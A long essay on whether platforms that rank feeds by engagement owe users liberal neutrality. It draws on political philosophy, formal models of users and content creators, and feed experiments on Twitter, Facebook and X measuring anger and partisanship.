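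Go-betweens such as matchmakers and brokers have always had this power, but each of them handles few relationships. Laws and languages shape relationships on a huge scale, but nobody can change a language quickly. Platform companies have both scale and control. Lazar gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg's decision to change Facebook's News Feed so that politically polarising posts would spread less. The decision affected an enormous number of people and didn't require anyone else's agreement.

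Lazar says that to govern is to settle, implement and, if necessary, enforce the norms that constitute an institution or community. He uses a thought experiment to show that governing does not require coercion. The residents of "Pre-Emptopolis" spend most of their time in a virtual world whose designers have made every forbidden act impossible. Nobody there can steal or hit anyone, so the place needs no police and has no laws to obey or break. The residents can still ask what gave the designers the right to decide what is possible. If that is a reasonable question, the state-only objection cannot depend on the fact that companies have no prisons.

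According to Lazar, power of this kind is suspect because it threatens three values: freedom from wrongful interference, equal standing between people, and a community's control over the terms of its shared life. A well-meaning company might rarely interfere wrongly with anyone and still violate the other two, because its users have no say in its decisions. Lazar's companion lecture, *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024), traces the commitment to neutrality to the same three values. The critic can therefore argue that because neutrality protects people from those who govern them, and platform companies govern their users, the companies owe users neutrality.

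The weak step is the claim that a company governs users by ranking a feed. Lazar himself distinguishes governing from merely influencing. A company that blocks copyright infringement is governing, because it puts a norm into practice, but a company that shows someone a targeted advertisement is only trying to influence him. A video app that keeps Tomas on the sofa looks more like the advertisement, because the company is trying to get more of his time, not to settle how its users should treat one another.

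A social feed is closer to government, because its weights help determine whose posts other people see. If comments count ten times as much as anything else, a woman who wants her friends to see her posts learns that provoking them helps. Lazar's argument therefore applies better to a social feed that favors comments than to someone watching videos alone. This is awkward for the critic, because watching alone is the clearest case of unequal treatment.

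### Three obstacles to a neutral justification

Lazar argues that neutrality of justification is harder for a platform to achieve than for a state. One reason is the number of decisions involved. A state can pass a few laws against the worst conduct and take no view on the rest, but a platform's designers have to decide how users can respond to a post, who will see it and where it will rank. They also have no natural baseline to return to, since someone has to build every alternative.

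This reason is the most convincing of the three for feeds, since even a chronological feed favours some posters over others. Ordering posts by date comes closer to neutrality, as Lazar says in the companion lecture, because nobody has to judge their merits. But the company must still make value judgments about everything else, including what to remove and what kinds of reply to allow. A company that weights comments at ten has made a further judgment that it could have avoided by ordering posts by date.

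Lazar's second reason is that platforms cannot permit an act without endorsing it. Offline, people can do most things unless the law stops them, so a state can permit an act it does not support. On a platform, users can do only what the designers make possible. The designers therefore contribute to whatever users do and cannot disown the results by pointing to users' free choices.

In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, Jørgensen (2023) commented on an earlier draft of the lecture and found this claim far too strong. She distinguishes generic options, such as posting text, from options that exist only because a social practice defines them, such as marrying or scoring a touchdown. A company that lets people post text does not endorse every sentence they write. During the Chinese protests of 2022, people got past the censors' filters by posting long blocks of text that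 repeated the characters for "good", "yes" and "correct", but the platforms did not endorse the protest by allowing those characters.

She also denies that the law's silence is neutral. American women could not get credit in their own names until 1974. Under the older doctrine of coverture, married women could not keep property of their own, because the law defined a wife as an extension of her husband. Nobody needed to threaten the women with punishment in either case, because they lacked the necessary status. Jørgensen concludes that the appeal to neutrality of justification is as much a sham in physical cities as on platforms.

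She is right about posting, but ranking is different. Letting people comment provides a generic option, but a company that also gives comments ten times the weight of other responses singles out one use of that option and rewards it with attention. Lazar gives public funding as an example of how a state endorses an activity, and a place at the top of the feed is a comparable benefit. The critic can therefore drop the claim that enabling an activity means endorsing it and still object to the weights.

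Lazar's third reason is that permissive rules turn out badly online. Offline, leaving people alone often produces tolerable results, which is part of neutrality's appeal. Online, he says, it "invariably results in a toxic mess", and he blames anonymity, fleeting encounters and platforms that reward confrontation. "Invariably" is hard to defend, because he counts email and messaging apps as part of the Algorithmic City, and most people use those without much trouble. Blaming platforms that reward confrontation also undermines his argument, because a company that does this is not leaving its users alone. The resulting mess may be evidence against its rewards rather than against permissive rules.

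All three reasons concern how hard neutrality is to achieve. They do not show that platforms owe it, and difficulty usually weakens a duty. Lazar himself recommends that platforms aim for a liberal pluralism instead, and Jørgensen also prefers pluralism. But neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on specific values such as tolerance. Fisher and colleagues allow this in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), although they think that AI systems cannot be politically neutral.

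If platforms do govern their users, they also can't defend ranking by watch time as neutral just because it is profitable. Lazar describes neutral justification as an appeal to things people can broadly agree on, which takes more than not picking a side. Suppose an official rents out the best hours on the public field to whoever pays him personally. He doesn't favour softball or cricket, but he has given the residents no reason they could accept. Profit is an equally poor reason for a platform company to offer users it governs, though it is an ordinary one if the company only sells them entertainment.

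### Stakes, exit and regulation

Lazar considers three objections to applying such demanding standards to platforms. One is that much less is at stake, since a state can take away someone's property, freedom or life, while a company can suspend their account or waste their time. Lazar agrees that the standards should depend on the stakes and that platforms currently have less power than states. But he says that small effects on many people add up, that platforms influence friendship and romance, which liberal states mostly leave alone, and that a handful of executives control the platforms.

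Adding up users' losses helps the critic less than it seems to. If a million users each lose thirty minutes in one evening, they lose 500,000 hours in total. That total can be a good reason to regulate, but neutrality is about how an institution treats each person, and each person's complaint about a single evening is small. Someone like Graff's Alice, whose feed gradually displaces her plan to learn French, has a larger complaint, but even she would probably have a weaker claim against the company than against a state. Since Patten already allows other weighty reasons to override the state's duty of neutrality, fairly ordinary commercial needs might override a company's.

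Another objection is that users can leave. Lazar first replies that one person's consent means little when other people's choices determine what he gets. If Tomas's boat club posts its meetings on only one network, he has to accept that network's ranking or miss the meetings. Lazar also argues that staying counts as consent only if a user has a reasonable alternative, and that a choice between two bad regimes gives neither authority. Finally, a company that tells people to accept its terms or leave does not treat them as equals with a say in how they live together.

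These replies work well for networks that people join because others are there. They are less convincing for a video app that Tomas watches alone and can delete without losing touch with anyone. Every rival app might also maximize watch time, but disliking every magazine at a newsstand doesn't give a reader a claim against the editors. Lazar's requirement that the alternative be legitimate assumes that the company governs, which the defender of such an app denies.

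The remaining objection is that states can regulate platforms, so any company that obeys the law has all the authority it needs. Lazar favours regulation but replies that it does not settle how companies should govern their users. A law might forbid a few designs, but the company would still have to choose among thousands of sets of weights. Lazar adds that platforms cross borders, so a state may be authorizing a company to govern people who never had a vote there. He also cites Elizabeth Anderson's argument that workers can object to power that is not accountable to them, even though employment law gives their bosses authority over them.

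Jørgensen would begin by asking how the rights of people under someone's power limit what that person may do, rather than who has the right to govern. Feminist philosophers such as Susan Okin and Iris Marion Young took this approach to families, markets and expectations about gender, all of which shape people's options without any order from the state. A critic who takes this approach doesn't have to show that a company resembles a state.

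If the power to shape people's options were enough to create a duty of neutrality, families, churches and chess clubs would have that duty too, yet few people expect them to be neutral between ways of living. Such power can still create other duties. A church may owe its members protection from abuse and the freedom to leave, but not equal time for atheism.

Unlike a church, which asks people to share its creed, a large platform invites everyone to join, whatever they believe. Brown reports Howard and Fisher's suggestion that platforms might have duties as free speech zones because of their voluntary public commitments. A company's commitments can extend beyond speech. In a statement to Congress quoted in *Beyond Social Media Analogues*, Zuckerberg said that "preventing people from seeing what matters most to them" would contradict Facebook's mission. Users who joined on those terms have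 a complaint if the ranking works against what matters most to them.

This is probably the critic's best basis for premise 4, though it is narrower than the premise. An app that openly advertised itself as a place to lose track of time would not owe Tomas neutrality. A company could also escape the duty, at least toward new users, by no longer making the claim.

### Markets and feeds

Liberals had a similar argument about markets long before ranked feeds existed. Ronald Dworkin's essay *Liberalism* (1978) defended the market as a way for governments to treat citizens as equals without judging how they live. What each person pays depends on how much other people want the same resources, and no official has to decide whose tastes are better. In the second part of *What Is Equality?* (1981), Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who each receive the same number of clamshells and use them to bid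 for everything on their island. The auction ends when nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. Dworkin's defence depends on the equal supply of shells, and he did not think real markets, with their inherited fortunes, were fair as they stood.

Will Kymlicka extended the idea to culture in *Liberal Individualism and Liberal Neutrality* (1989). In his "cultural marketplace", people compare ways of life and try to persuade one another, and the better ways can win support without help from the state. He wants people to judge what is worthwhile through their own associations rather than through the government.

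Critics reply that markets are not neutral either. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that people properly value different goods in different ways, such as love, respect, appreciation and use. Markets respond to what people want and can pay for, whatever their reasons, and dissatisfied customers can leave more easily than they can change anything. Turning a good into a commodity therefore favours one way of valuing it. Michael Sandel, in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), argues that buying and selling can change the goods themselves. In one of his examples, a group of Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents then came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a fee.

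A ranked feed resembles Dworkin's auction in that everyone's choices affect the result, but it adds an auctioneer with an interest in the outcome. Suppose the auctioneer on the island counts each shell from a shouting bidder as ten, because the noise draws a crowd that buys drinks from him. The survivors still start with equal shells, but the results no longer reflect what others give up for each person's choices. A company that earns money from engagement and sets the feed's ranking weights is in much the same position as the auctioneer.

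Bidding also takes more thought than watching. A survivor who bids for a fishing spot knows she will have fewer shells left for a hut, whereas Tomas, at minute 35, has not been comparing the next video with his boat. *Democracy Needs Reach* (2026) similarly distinguishes posts that spread because people pass them on to their followers from posts that software recommends because someone spent a certain number of seconds on something similar. People exercise much less agency in the second case. Kymlicka's marketplace needs people to recommend what they have found worthwhile, which they at least sometimes do when they pass on a post but usually don't when they linger over one.

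Shops also try to steer their customers. Supermarkets put sweets by the till, and few people accuse them of breaching liberal neutrality. A feed differs mainly in degree. The company can reorder it for each user every few seconds, using a record of what that user has previously failed to resist. Users of a social network may also be unable to find their friends on a rival one. The usual defence of unequal market outcomes, that they result from people's free choices, is therefore weaker for a feed than for a shop, though it still has some force.

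### The company's duty and the state's

A critic who cannot show that the company owes neutrality might instead accuse the state, which does owe it and allows the commercial default. But permitting something is not promoting it. Otherwise the state would also breach neutrality by allowing churches and motoring magazines. Jørgensen's examples show that legal omissions can exclude people, but Tomas needs no legal status to stop watching, whereas the women without credit lacked a status that only the law or an institution could give them.

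The accusation is more serious if courts protect engagement ranking as speech, because legislators may then be unable to change the default. But the same protection would presumably cover a company that ranked posts by date, or one that used a bridging algorithm, which promotes posts that get positive responses from people who usually disagree. Such a general protection passes Patten's test of equal treatment, on its face. The state would fail the test if it gave engagement feeds an advantage that it denied to their competitors, such as tax relief for services funded by advertising but not for those funded by subscriptions.

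A state can have good reason to act even if it has not breached neutrality. As *Democracy Needs Reach* argues, limits on market activity are legitimate when they promote important democratic goals. Benton (2025), in *The Commodification of Attention, Distrust & Resentment*, draws one such goal from John Rawls, who thought that people who disagree about how to live can share a just society only if they trust one another to keep to fair terms. They learn this trust in stages. Children trust their parents and follow the rules of the house, members of schools and churches trust one another to follow shared rules, and adults extend the same trust to fellow citizens whose beliefs they reject.

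Benton argues that engagement ranking may interrupt the last stage. Hateful and extremist posts provoke strong reactions, so the software shows them to more people. Citizens who keep seeing such posts may come to fear one another, which makes them less willing to cooperate on fair terms. They are left with a truce that each side keeps only until it can impose its own views. A state could act on this concern without giving up neutrality, because neutrality protects only reasonable conceptions of the good, and Rawls considered a doctrine unreasonable if it denied other citizens' freedom and equality.

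The evidence for this chain of events is thin, and Benton repeatedly says that it needs empirical research. The most precise figure in the argument is also misleading. Benton writes that content that provokes anger has a 34 percent higher engagement rate than other content. The figure comes from Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman's study of which *New York Times* articles readers emailed most. A one-standard-deviation increase in how much anger an article evoked raised its *odds* of making the most-emailed list by 34 percent, which would raise a 20 percent chance to about 25 percent. The same increase in awe raised the odds by 30 percent. Readers chose for themselves what to email, so the study did not test a ranking algorithm.

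Better evidence would strengthen the case for regulation, but it would not establish premise 4. Benton worries that citizens will stop trusting one another, and a feed of boat videos that keeps Tomas up until midnight does not threaten that trust.

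## Formal models of what engagement ranking selects

Premise 2 of the critic's argument is that engagement ranking in practice favours compulsive, novel or outrage-driven content. Only data can show whether it does, but economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of users and content creators that help show what would have to be true for the premise to hold. In these models, the premise is false under some fairly ordinary assumptions.

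### A user with two sets of preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would be fine. A company that ranks content has the same problem as the host, because it can observe what users consume but not how much they value it. The model assumes that the company wants only to make its users happy, so greed causes none of the problems it describes.

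Kleinberg and colleagues model a user watching a stream of items while two parts of her mind share control. The impulsive part, system 1, reacts to the item in front of her. If the item appeals to it, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the deliberate part, system 2, decides whether she stays. System 2 also decides whether she opens the app at all, taking into account how long system 1 is likely to keep her there. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as what she actually wants.

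Four numbers describe her situation:

- *p*, or moreishness, is the chance that an item appeals to system 1 and so carries her on to the next.
- *q*, or span, is the chance after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- *v̄* is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in the time an item takes.

A visit has two phases. At first she still gets something from the items. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each is worth *v̄* − *W* to her after subtracting the time. Then she has had enough, but she leaves only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. The second phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs her *W*. Adding the phases together gives

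average items watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average value of the visit = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If the value of using the app would be negative, system 2 keeps the user off it, so viewing and value are both zero. As long as items are worth more than the time they take, a longer span increases both. Greater moreishness increases viewing but reduces value.

Suppose a feed can start a viewer on any of five woodworking series, and that an episode is worth 3 to her while she is interested and the time it takes is worth 1.

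| Series | *p* | *q* | Episodes watched | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening tools, self-contained episodes | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Sharpening tools, with teasers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Sharpening tools, with cliffhangers | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Building a stool, self-contained episodes | 0 | 0.75 | 4 | 8 |
| Building a boat, self-contained episodes | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |

If the feed offers only the three sharpening series, ranking by viewing puts the one with cliffhangers first, though she values it least. She gains 4 from the two episodes she wants, then loses 3 on three more that she doesn't. If every series is self-contained, the same rule puts the boat series first, which she watches longest and also values most.

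The cliffhangers and the boat both keep her watching for five episodes, so the company can't tell from session length that one is worth ten times as much to her as the other. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) presents a later model with the same two systems. Once system 2 chooses to engage, the model treats everything the user then consumes as a single item, because those impulsive choices reveal nothing about what type of user she is.

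If the company kept strengthening the cliffhangers, viewing would rise to six episodes at *p* = 0.8, where the visit is worth nothing to her. Beyond that point she would stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with exactly zero value. By the same reasoning, Tomas would give up an app that regularly kept him for fifty minutes, since those evenings are worth −10 to him. The company would maximize his use by keeping him for forty minutes, when the minutes he regrets cancel the ones he wanted. Being able to quit lets him avoid evenings that are worse than nothing, provided he can predict them, but it doesn't ensure that the evenings he spends on the app are good.

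### When engagement and value part

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the content that maximizes engagement is worse for the user than the best available, it either is more moreish or has both a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case doesn't require any impulsiveness. Suppose a short series explains a repair well, with *v̄* = 5 and *q* = 0.5, and a padded version has *v̄* = 2 and *q* = 0.8. If neither is moreish and *W* is again 1, the user watches two episodes of the short series and gains 8, or five episodes of the padded one and gains 5.

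Some economists reach similar conclusions about users who have no self-control problem. The user in *Engagement Maximization* (2022) understands how the company releases information and chooses the best moment to stop. In *Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024), a user needs information to make a decision, and the company benefits when she waits, although waiting is bad for her. If she is more impatient than the company, it can reveal a little information early and delay the rest. Premise 2 lists compulsive, novel and outrage-driven content but not this kind of delay, so it may be too narrow.

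Moreishness isn't always bad for users either, since people often enjoy what grips them. Suppose adding hooks also makes the sharpening series more fun, so an episode's value rises steadily from 3 at *p* = 0 towards 5 as *p* approaches 1. The value of a visit then climbs from 4 to a peak of 5 at *p* = 0.5, where she watches three episodes. Up to that point, a company that follows engagement also makes her better off. But her viewing keeps rising until *p* is about 0.88, where she watches nine or ten episodes and gains nothing from the visit.

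Engagement is a good guide when no available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If *m* is the highest moreishness on offer, every item's value lies within *d* of some typical value *v*₀, and the best feed for the user lasts *T* items on average, then

loss from ranking by engagement ≤ 2*dT* + *m*(*v*₀ + *d*)/(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.05, *d* = 0.1, *v*₀ = 3 and *T* = 5, she loses at most about 1.2 on a visit worth about 10. A platform with content like this would be a counterexample to premise 2.

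A company could look for signs of which case it is in by surveying people after their visits. In the model, once visits are long enough, satisfaction falls with length if *p* is greater than *q* and rises with length if *q* is greater. The company could also check whether a change that lengthens visits makes fewer people open the app, or whether many people leave as soon as the feed suggests a break.

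Kleinberg and colleagues also extend the model to an app that shows several thumbnails at once. More thumbnails give system 2 more to choose from, but also make it more likely that something will tempt system 1. If each thumbnail has an independent 20 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five will is 67 percent. A company that chose the number of thumbnails by testing engagement would tend to show more than is best for users, though the paper includes an example where the company shows too few.

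### Creators who respond to the ranking

In this model the company chooses from content that already exists. But people make videos and posts partly to win a place in the feed, so the objective also affects what they make. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for one recommendation. Each decides how much to spend on quality, which users like, and on "gaming tricks" such as clickbait headlines or offensive wording, which users dislike. Both increase engagement, but tricks are the cheaper way to get it. The software recommends the most engaging item that the user would still choose over doing something else. In the simplest version,

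engagement = quality + tricks

value to user = quality − tricks/*t* + *b*

cost to creator = quality + *g* × tricks.

Here *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, *b* is what she gets from an item made with no effort, and *g* is the cost of tricks relative to quality, between 0 and 1.

In this model, quality and clickbait rise together, so creators don't specialise in one or the other. Adding clickbait increases a creator's engagement until the user is about to leave. To add more, the creator has to improve the content enough to keep her. If *t* and *b* are both 1, an item with 1 unit of clickbait needs no quality, but an item with 1.5 units needs 0.5 units of quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality never falls as clickbait increases, provided that all users are equally tolerant and clickbait is costly to produce.

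The table applies their formulas to two creators and equally tolerant users, again with *t* = *b* = 1. Each figure is an average for the item the user sees.

| How the feed picks an item | Quality | Tricks | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| By engagement, tricks free (*g* = 0) | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, tricks at half the cost of quality (*g* = 0.5) | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |

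When the feed picks at random, creators have no reason to work on either quality or clickbait, and the user gets plain items that do her no harm. When clickbait tricks take no effort, ranking by engagement gives her content as good as ranking by quality would, but creators add clickbait until she gains nothing from it. If users are equally tolerant and *b* is positive, engagement ranking always leaves them worse off than random selection. A defender who says that competition for engagement has improved online video could therefore be right about quality, even if the videos are worth less to viewers.

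In the last row, quality falls when tricks take more effort, which looks odd. It happens because creators still need tricks to compete, and the effort they put into them can't go into quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a company might improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, as X has done, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game it. That conclusion is only about quality. In the table, making tricks easier raises quality from 0.14 to 0.67 but leaves the user slightly worse off.

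Engagement ranking is less likely to raise quality when users vary a lot in their tolerance for tricks. Each creator then targets one group of users, and winning a small group isn't worth much effort. In some cases with *N* widely separated groups, average quality is at most 1/*N* even though tricks take no effort, compared with 2/3 for a feed that ranks by quality. With enough groups, ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. With two groups, users can be better off under engagement ranking than under random selection if the groups are fairly similar, and worse off if they are far apart.

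Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and tricks in survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users about the top ten tweets in their personalized and chronological feeds. They measured quality by the number of favourites and tricks by readers' ratings of the author's anger. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the personalized feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But favourites are a poor measure of quality because they are a form of engagement. If anger attracts favourites directly, the same correlation would appear even if angry tweets were no better than others.

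The model also assumes that users can judge an item's quality and tricks before they choose it, so its clickbait deceives nobody. Real clickbait often hides an item's poor quality until users click, which could leave them worse off than the model allows.

### Inferring value from several signals

A company can usually observe more than session length. Milli and colleagues use Twitter's "See less often" button as an anchor for judging what other actions reveal about value. In an invented example, suppose users value half of their notifications and press the button on 2 percent of all notifications. If they never press it on a notification they value, they press it on 4 percent of those they don't.

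Suppose people press the button on 0.4 percent of the notifications they reply to. If replying doesn't change how readily people press the button on something they don't value, then 10 percent of those notifications (0.4 divided by 4) are unvalued and 90 percent are valued. By the same reasoning, if they press it on 1.2 percent of the notifications whose video they watch, 70 percent of those are valued.

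The method also requires assuming that other behaviour affects button presses only in ways the model includes. This caused trouble on Twitter, where people tended to open a notification before pressing the button, presumably because they needed to see it before judging it. When Milli and colleagues left this link out, most behaviours, including watching the video, counted in the model as evidence that the user did *not* value the post. With the link included, the model estimated a 65 percent chance that a user valued a notification she clicked on and 93 percent for one she replied to. To get these figures, the researchers also had to assume that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose.

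The method may work worst on the content that premise 2 is about. In Kleinberg's model, a user controlled by system 1 goes straight to the next item, so she is unlikely to stop and press a button. If compulsive posts therefore attract few presses, the method will overrate them. The method estimated a 95 percent chance that users valued a notification after lingering on it for more than 12 seconds, but a compulsive post would also make them linger. Milli and colleagues say that a measure of value needs checking against evidence such as surveys and studies of why people behave as they do. They note that some people favourite a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

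### Preferences that the feed changes

All these methods treat the user's preferences as fixed, as do the standard recommendation algorithms discussed in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), even though what people watch can change what they like. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that choosing a recommender therefore means choosing how it will affect its users, and that training for long-run results creates an incentive to make their preferences easier to satisfy. A woman might enjoy both gardening videos and political arguments until her feed leaves her interested only in the arguments. The new feed is worse by her old preferences but better by her new ones, so the rule "give her what she prefers" can't settle whether the change was good. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable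 Reward Functions* (2024) shows formally that an objective that adds up satisfaction over time must specify which preferences to use at each moment, a choice current training methods make implicitly. If the company uses her later preferences, it counts the feed's influence on her as proof that the feed serves her well. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) suggests asking which changes she would consent to, since people often welcome a change in their tastes. This is a better test, but a feed might shape those wishes too, and the company would still need a reason for giving them priority.

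### From the models to real platforms

The theorems show what follows if content and users have certain properties, but not how often they do on YouTube or TikTok. Kleinberg and colleagues leave the question of how content differs between platforms and between users to later research. Economists have measured self-control problems with social media, which suggests that *p* is above zero for many people. But in the example where hooks make the series more fun, *p* is above zero even at the point that is best for the user. To apply the model, a researcher would need to know how users' satisfaction changes when a particular platform increases engagement.

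The models also give little information about which subjects or styles benefit. Moreishness is whatever leads a user to the next item, which could be a cliffhanger, an argument or a cute animal. Immorlica and colleagues use offensive tweets as one example of tricks, but the same equations apply to flashy thumbnails. The theory therefore supports premise 2's claim about compulsive content more than its claim about outrage, which holds only if increasing engagement through outrage takes less effort than increasing it through quality. Neither model has a variable for novelty.

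Even a company's own records may not show how much its users gain. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates how much engagement Netflix's recommendations add compared with other ways of choosing what to show. It makes no precise claim about whether viewers are better off, because the same increase in viewing could have several causes, each with different implications for their welfare.

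## Feed experiments on outrage, hostility and novelty

Researchers have tried to find out which posts an engagement ranking shows real people, a question the formal models leave open. They compare what one person would see under two rankings, or assign people to different feeds at random. Premise 2 lists compulsive, novel and outrage-driven content, and each needs its own evidence, because a cliffhanger can keep someone watching without making her angry, and an angry post can be familiar to its readers. Nearly all the experiments so far concern anger and political hostility.

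A ranking favours angry posts if it shows more of them than another ranking would. Most of these studies compare it with a chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows.

### Anger on Twitter

Smitha Milli and five colleagues carried out the most direct test in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who completed the study a total of 1,730 times over 17 days. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each user's personalized feed while hiding them from the user. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then answered questions about both sets, mixed in random order.

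The table gives some of the average answers. Emotion scores run from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), partisanship from 0 to 2, and the wish to see similar tweets from −1 (no) to 1 (yes).

| Outcome | Chronological feed | Engagement feed | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.12 |
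| Partisanship | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Share of tweets hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 0.24 |
| Wish to see similar tweets, all topics | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Wish to see similar tweets, politics only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

The difference in authors' anger is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but describing it as half a standard deviation makes it seem larger than it is. The researchers calculated that standard deviation from users' averages, which vary less than single tweets do. On the questionnaire's scale, the ranking made the average tweet about a fifth of a point angrier, and the average in both feeds fell between "not at all" and "slightly".

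The effect was stronger among political tweets, where authors' anger rose by 0.75 standard deviations. In the engagement feed, 62 percent of political tweets expressed some anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. The two feeds contained about the same number of political tweets, so the ranking mainly changed which ones people saw. Readers also felt a little worse about their political opponents afterward (0.17 standard deviations) and a little better about their own side (0.08).

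The users' ratings support the critic less than the study's headline result suggests. Users slightly preferred the engagement feed overall (p = 0.022). They wanted its political tweets somewhat less than the chronological feed's (p = 0.005), but the engagement feed's political tweets still averaged 0.47, about halfway between "indifferent" and "yes", so the ranking didn't fill their feeds with tweets they rejected.

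The participants were younger and more often Democrats than American Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a row may have tired them. Their own politics probably doesn't explain the results, because labels from the language model GPT-4 for the same tweets showed a similar pattern. A separate study from the same period, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that the ranking also favoured some users' political allies. For 51 far-left participants, it amplified tweets from far-left accounts they followed by 21.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.0 to 42.6). The estimate for right-leaning accounts was −11.2 percent, but its interval (−32.8 to 12.4) included zero.

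### Ranking by what users ask for

A defender of engagement ranking could reply to the comparison with date order that people may prefer the angrier tweets from the accounts they follow, and would pick them by hand if they could. Milli's team tested this in an exploratory analysis by building a third feed from each user's answers. They took the roughly twenty tweets the user had rated, put those marked "yes" first and those marked "no" last, broke ties at random and kept the top ten.

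This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. So the engagement ranking showed users more angry tweets than they would have chosen one by one. This comparison is better evidence for premise 2 than the one with date order.

The calmer feed was more one-sided, however. Nearly all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. The feed showed less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side as before. It also did not significantly change how users felt about either side.

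Users therefore say they want some of the hostility in an engagement feed, and for that part premise 3, that many users reject the feed's standard on reflection, looks doubtful. When the researchers made a small change to the method, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became far less hostile and didn't show users more of their own side. But this added a value of the researchers' own, since the users hadn't asked for ties to be broken that way.

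Twenty tweets is also a small pool, and Twitter's algorithm had already chosen about half of them. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if there had been more to pick from. A company that ranked by stated preference could choose from many more posts, and people would presumably start writing to suit the new ranking.

### Date order as a comparison

A chronological feed favors accounts that post often. Suppose a user follows 19 friends who each post once a day and a news agency that posts 57 times a day. The agency supplies three quarters of the feed, although it is only one of the 20 accounts the user follows. This suits someone who likes breaking news but not someone who follows people for their occasional long posts.

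The same thing happened on Twitter. According to the supplement to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, the news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in participants' chronological feeds and only 14 times in their engagement feeds. Accounts advertising video game bargains also appeared much more often in the chronological feeds. Part of the extra anger in the engagement feeds may therefore reflect the loss of news agencies and shopping tips, which are rarely angry. Comparing the engagement feeds with a different baseline could make the effect larger or smaller.

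The deployed ranking isn't a pure case of engagement maximization either. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter by then, appeared 1,387 times in the engagement feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones, a far bigger gain than any other account's. During the study, the news outlet Platformer alleged that the company had added code to boost his tweets, which he denied. If the allegation was true, some of the difference between the feeds came from the owner's instructions rather than from predicted clicks.

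Earlier algorithmic ranking also affects what appears in a chronological feed. People find accounts to follow through recommendations, and writers learn what gets attention, so the posts may already be angrier than they would have been on a network that had never ranked by engagement. If so, comparing a chronological feed with an engagement-ranked one understates the long-term effect of engagement ranking.

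Comparing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one is still useful because it shows what would change if a company replaced one with the other, which is what a regulator or a user choosing between them needs to know. It doesn't measure how far the engagement-ranked feed is from neutral, because ordering posts by date also favours some posts over others.

### Turning the algorithm off and on

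Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this with Meta's cooperation in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. During the 2020 US election, they moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default feeds to chronological ones. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less content that the researchers classified as uncivil or as containing slurs, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources.

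This result is mixed for premise 2. Facebook's algorithm showed people more uncivil content than date order did, as the critic would predict. But the algorithms on both platforms showed people less political and less untrustworthy content. Returning to date order to reduce incivility would therefore have exposed people to more untrustworthy content.

The experiment is better known for finding no significant effect on users' political attitudes, including their hostility towards the other party, in surveys over the following months. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* reports that companion experiments, which cut reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, didn't change attitudes either. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, interpreted the results as showing the limits of altering feeds to reduce polarization.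 These results are weaker evidence on premise 2, which is about what a ranking favours, because a feed could show people a great deal of abuse without changing their opinion of anyone.

The experiment also only tested turning the algorithm off for people who already used it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested turning it both on and off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. About a quarter of them had used the chronological feed beforehand.

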